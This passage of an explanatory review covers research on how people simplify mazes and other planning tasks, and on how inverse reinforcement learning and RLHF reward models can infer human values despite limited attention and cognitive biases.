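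These controls don't rule out the possibility that people keep the whole maze in mind and notice some obstacles more than others as a side effect of searching for a route. Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten alternative predictors. Two counted how often standard search algorithms ran into each obstacle. Two were based on theories about how people represent the states they expect to visit, and the other six used measures like the distance from an obstacle to the start, the goal or the route. For this comparison they used a richer version of the theory, in which people revise the construal as they plan and only adding obstacles to it takes effort.

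They put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed each in turn, and recorded how much this worsened AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. For recall in the mazes with important distant obstacles, removing the construal predictions worsened AIC by 112 points, and removing any one of the alternatives worsened it by at most 6. In the first study, however, removing an obstacle's distance from the person's route worsened AIC by 1,080 points, and removing the construal predictions worsened it by 499. Distance from the route was also the best predictor of the ratings in the second study, but it cannot explain why people remember the obstacles that work like the truck on the bridge.

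### Keeping an old construal

A construal that suits one problem may not suit the next. In an experiment published in 1935, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they think of the box only as a container, an error that psychologists call functional fixedness. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho points out that people know a box can be tacked to a wall, and accept the solution when they see it. They also try many other ideas, such as melting the candle onto the wall.

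Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, attribute the error to the mental effort of keeping details in mind, as in value-guided construal, and of switching to a different way of simplifying. They built mazes from blocks with notches cut into them. A person can treat each block as solid, which is simpler, or also represent the notches, which sometimes provide a shortcut. Ho's article compares this to walking through a city, where people normally treat a building as one large obstacle even though they might be able to walk through its corridors.

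In the first of two preregistered studies, 377 people solved 12 training mazes and then 8 test mazes. People who had learned to ignore useless notches often kept ignoring notches when one would have given a better route. The type of training had a large effect on the test mazes (coefficient −1.90, standard error 0.17), according to the slides for Ho's lecture. The difference between the training groups shrank during the test, but most of it remained at the end. The second study had 294 participants. A model with both costs explained people's good routes, bad routes and reaction times.

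A calculation with invented numbers shows how this rigidity can be efficient. Suppose a notch saves 4 steps, worth 1 point each, keeping notches in mind subtracts 2 points per maze, and switching to the more detailed construal subtracts 5 points once. For a single maze, switching loses 3 points (4 − 2 − 5), so taking the longer route is better. Over eight mazes, switching gains 11 points (8 × 2 − 5). People who don't know how many shortcuts are coming may reasonably keep the old construal in the first few mazes, although this later turns out to be a mistake.

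A modeller can make almost any stubborn behaviour look efficient by setting a high enough penalty for switching. The reaction times are a partial check on this, because the penalty for complexity that helps to explain people's routes also predicts how long they take. Whether or not rigidity is efficient, it makes people's goals harder for a machine to infer. Two people who want the same thing can take different routes through the same maze because of mazes they solved earlier, which the machine may never have observed.

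### How could anyone find the best construal?

The main objection to value-guided construal is that it seems to demand more thinking than it saves. To find the best construal, a person has to make a plan with each of many construals and test each plan in the full task. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) call this paradoxical, because it would be easier to plan with every obstacle in mind from the start. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and the program Ho and colleagues used evaluated all of them. Twenty obstacles would allow more than a million.

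Ho and colleagues reply that their calculation is not a process model but a standard of optimality. It determines the best construal so that they can compare people with it, and leaves open how people find a good one. In the lecture, Ho suggests that people could start with an empty construal and try progressively larger ones. If the best construal contains two of seven obstacles, this search would reach it after trying at most 29 of the 128 possible construals. Each one tried would still need testing against the real maze, so the suggestion only makes the problem smaller. A standard can be useful even if nobody computes it, but a forward model also has to predict where people fall short of the standard, which depends on how they search.

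Chen and colleagues propose a process that avoids comparing construals altogether. Their "Just in Time" model starts with only the dot, the goal and the black cross in mind, and works as follows:

1. Plan a route, with some randomness, using only what is in mind.
2. Imagine following the route one square at a time, and check each new square against the maze on the screen.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, add it to the construal and plan again from there.
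4. Gradually forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

The construal is whatever remains in memory when the imagined dot reaches the goal. Chen and colleagues tested the model on data from Ho's mazes and on a new task in which people predict where a ball will land after falling through obstacles. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour.

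| Measure | "Just in Time" | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering obstacles with the mouse, one study | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering obstacles with the mouse, another study | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall in the ball task | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall in ball scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The two models are hard to tell apart on recall in the mazes, where their predictions correlate at 0.95. "Just in Time" does much better in the mouse studies, but those suit it especially well because people have to discover obstacles as they go. Value-guided construal describes the best selection of obstacles for someone who can already see them all.

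The specially designed ball scenes are a stronger test. Some contained obstacles that the ball would hit but that would not change which of five sections of the floor it landed in. According to value-guided construal, people should ignore these. Other scenes contained obstacles that the ball had only about an even chance of hitting, but that would greatly change where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember this second kind better than the first. "Just in Time" predicts the reverse, because an imagined ball hits the second kind less often. People's memories matched the "Just in Time" prediction, and Chen and colleagues had not adjusted either model to the new scenes.

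This is good evidence that people remember what they come across while imagining events, whether or not it affects the outcome. It is weaker evidence about planning, because people don't choose where a falling ball goes. In a maze, the models make different predictions when two routes look equally good and an obstacle further along blocks one of them. Value-guided construal predicts that people will generally keep that obstacle in mind, while "Just in Time" predicts that only those who first consider the blocked route will.

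Chen and colleagues also compared the models on 40 randomly generated mazes, and penalized each for the length of its route, the amount of searching and the number of obstacles held in mind. "Just in Time" did best under most combinations of penalties. Value-guided construal did best only when there was no penalty for searching and a small one for memory, and planning with every obstacle did best when the penalty was large for searching and small for memory. "Just in Time" also kept fewer obstacles in mind on average than value-guided construal, because it leaves out obstacles on routes it hasn't tried. But the scenes in both tasks were static and had at most a handful of relevant objects. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar places, such as their home town, people may recall useful landmarks before they imagine any route.

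### The effect of where things are

Neither model allows for how visual attention spreads across a scene. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a reanalysis of the awareness ratings from Ho's first two studies and a new study with 35 people. They had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the centre of the maze, and an eye tracker checked that they did.

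In all three datasets, people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles furthest from it. This held even after da Silva Castanheira and colleagues accounted for how useful each obstacle was. People's ratings were also closer to the optimal construal when the useful obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze, which fits earlier evidence that people can direct their attention to one side of what they see.

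To capture this spillover, they averaged value-guided construal's predictions over obstacles within three squares of each other, like a spotlight that cannot pick out a single object. This version fitted the ratings better in all three datasets. In the new study, though, the improvement came entirely from mazes with useful obstacles on both sides. Averaging made the fit worse when the useful obstacles were all on one side.

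A peer reviewer suggested that people might trace the route with their attention. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that this could not explain why people in Ho's study remembered important obstacles far from the route. This is a good objection to the idea that people trace only the final route, but someone who first imagines a blocked route, as in the "Just in Time" model, would also come across distant obstacles. The attention study used the simplest version of value-guided construal and did not test whether adding a spotlight would improve "Just in Time".

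People solved mazes faster on the trials where their ratings were further from the optimal construal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better construal makes planning easier. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues think other features of the mazes, such as having the useful obstacles on one side, may explain this. Nearly everyone solved the mazes efficiently, so any harm from a poor construal would have been hard to measure.

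People also differed a good deal in how they spread their attention. Some concentrated on one side of the maze even when the useful obstacles were on both, and those who did this in one set of mazes tended to do it in the other. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues used one set of mazes to set the width of the spotlight for each person, and these individual widths predicted ratings in the other set much better than a shared width did. But they could not find a suitable width for 7 of the 35 people, and they warn that each person completed few trials.

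## Tests of inferring biases and values from behaviour

A machine that learns from behaviour has to invert value-guided construal, inferring what someone overlooked from what they did. Ho and several colleagues have tried this with simulated drivers, and have also tried to jointly infer what someone overlooked and what they want.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

A driver might cross a patch of ice even though a slightly longer route would avoid it. Standard IRL assumes that the driver knew about the ice, so it can explain the route only if the driver doesn't mind ice or acts partly at random. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) also allow for the possibility that the driver may have planned without the ice in mind.

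Their example is a grid in which a car earns 100 points for reaching a goal. Each move costs 1 or 2 points, hitting a traffic cone costs 10, and hitting a parked car costs 100 and ends the trip. Ice costs nothing in itself, but a car on ice has a 0.4 probability of slipping sideways, perhaps into something else. As in the maze experiments, each object that the driver keeps in mind costs 1 point. To the value of representation of a construal $C$, Banerjee and colleagues add a term for the driver's habits of attention:

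$$P_\lambda(C) \propto \exp\Big(\text{VOR}(C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

Here $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in the construal, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. Someone who has always driven in southern California might have a negative $\lambda_i$ for ice. In the example, a driver with a $\lambda_i$ of −10 for ice crosses the first of two ice patches but avoids the second. With a $\lambda_i$ of −100, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

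To infer the weights from a path, the machine does the following:

1. For each possible construal, work out how the driver would act with only those objects in mind.
2. Calculate how probable the observed actions are under each construal.
3. Multiply this by the probability that a driver with weights $\lambda$ would form that construal, and add up the results for all construals.
4. Find the weights that make the total as large as possible.

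In symbols, with $\pi_C$ for the plan made with construal $C$:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_C P_\lambda(C) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the machine 125 trips by each driver. It recovered the weights for ice and cones well but those for parked cars poorly, because overlooking a parked car loses so many points that the bias rarely changes what the driver does. A driver who is certain to crash loses about 200 points, counting the penalty and the missed goal. Even with a weight of −50, a driver loses only 51 points by keeping the car in mind, so the driver does so and behaves just like someone with a weight of +50. Hitting a cone loses only 10 points, so a driver with the same weight of −50 ignores it, and the collisions reveal the bias.

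The most dangerous biases could therefore be the hardest to detect. But this result depends on the theory's assumption that people nearly always notice what matters most, which doesn't fit drivers who hit parked cars because they didn't see them.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether IRL could find a reward function that accounts for inattentive driving. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to notice cones and ignore ice. They gave the IRL algorithm the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, change the discount factor and adjust two kinds of randomness. The best-fitting policy was still more erratic than the driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly crossed one of two ice patches, whereas the driver had crossed both about equally often. The researchers chose this road layout to show that IRL can fail, so the result does not show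 how often it fails.

Researchers still apply the standard assumption to real people. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of museum visitors walking among 13 exhibits to infer what attracts them. The method allows for noisy choices but not for visitors failing to notice an exhibit, so it could wrongly infer that they are uninterested in it.

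For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten traffic scenes from a public dataset by Waymo, the self-driving car company. In many of them, the driver had to merge, give way or change lanes. Planning from scratch for every construal would have taken too long, so they used a neural network that could already drive and hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. The biases concerned how the visible vehicle was moving, such as whether it was approaching. The machine reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips each, about 12 minutes of driving. Beyond roughly that amount, more data didn't help.

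Real drivers would probably require more data, because here the machine interpreted the behaviour with the same model that had produced it. The simulated drivers also kept one construal for a whole trip, whereas a real driver's attention shifts when a new hazard appears. The biggest limitation for value alignment is that the machine was given the rewards, which it would normally have to infer.

### Inferring concepts and values together

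Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, which Ho co-wrote, that a machine that does not already know people's rewards cannot infer their values without working out which concepts they are using. If someone standing in a bike lane doesn't know what a bike lane is, a machine that assumes they do might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make a broader case, drawing on philosophy, cognitive science and deep learning.

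The machine considers every combination of a reward function $R$ and a set of beliefs $\tilde{T}$ about what each action leads to:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \text{path}) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R, \tilde{T})$$

Standard IRL assumes that $\tilde{T}$ equals $T$, the true rule for what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much this could change the value of the policy that the machine learns:

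$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

The last term is the largest disagreement between what an action does and what the person expects it to do, on a scale from 0 to 2. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows quickly as the disagreement, the rewards or the discount factor increases. But the limit is too loose to be informative when the disagreement is large. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. Someone who mistakes an open passage for a wall has the maximum disagreement of 2, for which the formula allows a gap of 180. The simulations are better evidence than the formula that the problem is real.

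The simulations use the notched blocks from Ho's study of rigidity. In the accompanying story, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant and doesn't realize that she can walk through certain unlocked buildings. The machine observes her in three mazes. She goes to the bakery in the one maze where she can reach it without going through a building, and to the restaurant in the other two. Standard IRL confidently infers that she prefers the restaurant, because she went there more often. The joint method allows for the possibility that she doesn't know about the unlocked buildings. If she doesn't, only a preference for the bakery explains all three trips. The method infers her preference correctly, but only because she could choose between the bakery and the restaurant in one of the mazes.

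Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people the paths of four simulated walkers, who either noticed the notches or didn't, and who preferred one goal or the other. They asked what each walker had noticed and which goal it preferred. For three walkers, 98% or 99% of people identified the preferred goal. For the one like Alice, 70% did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People's answers about preferences correlated more strongly with those of the joint method (0.970) than with those of standard IRL (0.757).

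Each correlation comes from only four data points, one per walker. The instructions also explained that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The study therefore shows that people can reason this way once told of the possibility, but they might not think of it themselves. The machine had similar help, since it only had to consider whether the walker understood notches. Rane and colleagues say that such a simple, hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in the real world.

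### Learning from human play

An earlier approach was to predict what people do without inferring their goals or construals. Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues tested this approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players cook and deliver onion soup. Agents that had practised only with other AI agents did well together but much worse with people. In one kitchen, they usually expected their partner to move around it in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

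Carroll and colleagues trained a network to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and had a new agent practise with the imitation. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitation did better than the other two agents in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The imitation behaved more randomly than an AI partner, so the agent may have done better simply because it learned to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely.

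Later work suggests variety does help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one of the same kitchens. Only the agent trained on diverse ways of cooperating scored higher than the average for people with an expert human partner.

These agents all assume that their partner wants the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent that had trained with a range of high-scoring partners added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends training with partners who have their own preferences, even ones that lower the score.

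### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle what someone wants. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The machine observes only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. Even if it knew what the driver on the icy road would do in every possible situation, all of these explanations would fit:

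- The driver wants nothing, and would act this way whatever their goals were.
- The driver is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
- The driver hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

More generally, if a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the opposite reward function. Whatever the machine then does for the driver is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy, judged by some reward function that fits the behaviour.

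Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a short extra instruction turns the policy into one of the three absurd explanations. These three are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. A realistic account would have to specify many biases, so its program is probably longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

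Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, predict people's actions without inferring their beliefs or desires. They have a language model write short programs that could have produced someone's actions, then use the most probable programs to predict what the person will do next. In a grid game, this method predicted people's moves as accurately as other people did.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share what the paper calls "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality, an obvious candidate, would work in practice, partly because it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

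Ho's experiments avoid that doubt because the experimenter chooses the goal and measures how well people pursue it. Paying people to reach the end of a maze lets psychologists treat the reward as known and study separately how people plan. A machine that doesn't know people's goals could then assume that they plan in a similar way. Observing behaviour can't prove this assumption, but it is much more plausible than assuming that a driver always does the opposite of what they want.

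### When a wrong model of people does harm

Any model of human biases will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error can lead a machine to infer a very wrong reward function when actions vary continuously, as with how hard someone presses a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. Their construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the machine observed, which is unlikely to happen in practice.

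They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define the reward function, $\pi$ the person's real policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ the model of it. Then, under a condition described below,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ in a given state and $c$ is a positive constant. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the inferred rewards. The condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. This fails in some simple navigation tasks.

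Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a network to imitate them. They started with a model that assumed near-optimal play and gradually mixed in the imitation network. As they did, estimates of where the players wanted to land became steadily more accurate. But this procedure moves the model directly towards how people actually play, and an engineer who guesses the wrong bias could move it further away.

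In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how wrong assumptions about a person's bias affect inferences about their reward function. They used simulated people because nobody can check a real person's true reward function. Assuming softmax choice when the person had a different bias was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better. When the simulated person was short-sighted, assuming even the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming softmax choice.

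Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make someone's goals easier to infer if the machine models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had. The machine typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to about 50%.

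In a less encouraging case from the *Overcooked* study, Carroll and colleagues gave a planning agent a model of its simulated partner. The agent cooperated well when the model was exact, but it got stuck in loops and did much worse when the model was trained in the same way as the partner on the other half of the recorded games.

The kind of error may matter more than its size. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a machine that is wrong about which options a person had can infer the opposite of what they want, but some errors of this type provably make no difference on average. In Milli and Dragan's example, the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring goals, which is another reason not to judge a model by its predictions alone.

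### Language models trained on human ratings

Grids and simulated roads are very different from the setting of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. In RLHF, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. It is reasonable to doubt that research on how people plan routes has much bearing on RLHF.

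However, the standard reward model makes the same assumption as IRL. It uses softmax choice with two options, so that the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B are $(r_A - r_B)/\tau$, where $r$ is an answer's reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that raters have limited attention and proposes

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ can be different for every comparison and $\eta$ is a default preference, such as for the answer that comes first. An even split between raters can then mean that the answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The standard model always assumes that they are about equally good. A fluent but subtly misleading answer could therefore score almost as well as an honest one.

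Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In an invented example, A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, because A's strengths are hard to see. They prefer B to C 90% of the time, because the difference is obvious. With equal numbers of each comparison, the standard model ranks answers by the sum of their win rates. B comes first with 1.35 (0.45 + 0.90) and A second with 1.15 (0.55 + 0.60), although most raters prefer A to B.

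More votes of the same kind don't help, because doubling both the difference in reward and the temperature leaves the votes unchanged. Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and found inconsistencies that no single set of scores could produce and that chance could not explain. This fits the theory, but could also be because different voters want different things. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, response times gave information that single choices did not about the size of the difference, so recording how long raters take might help.

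Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for raters' biases. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model then uses

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(D - D_0)}}$$

where $D_0$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a high temperature and so has less influence. Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to elicit biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, usually with three biased choices for every sound one. The resulting language models were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

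The raters in this test were simulated, and each question had an answer the researchers could treat as correct. The method also reduces the weight of a biased choice but does not reverse the choice. If three of four raters make the same mistake on a question, the reward model still learns it unless the fourth rater's choice gets more than three times the weight of each of the others. Success therefore depends on the language model that does the judging. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where this model systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. Those labels are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs.

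Raters' working conditions may matter as well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged psychological strain could shift raters' preferences in a consistent direction, and proposes auditing trained models for the effects.

This research supports the general claim that models of human limits matter for RLHF, but it doesn't test Ho's theory of value-guided construal. Xing's model builds on rational inattention, an economic theory of how people decide which information is worth the effort of processing, and Horter and colleagues rely on a language model's judgement. A direct test would involve asking raters which parts of each answer they remember after choosing, as Ho and colleagues did with obstacles in a maze.
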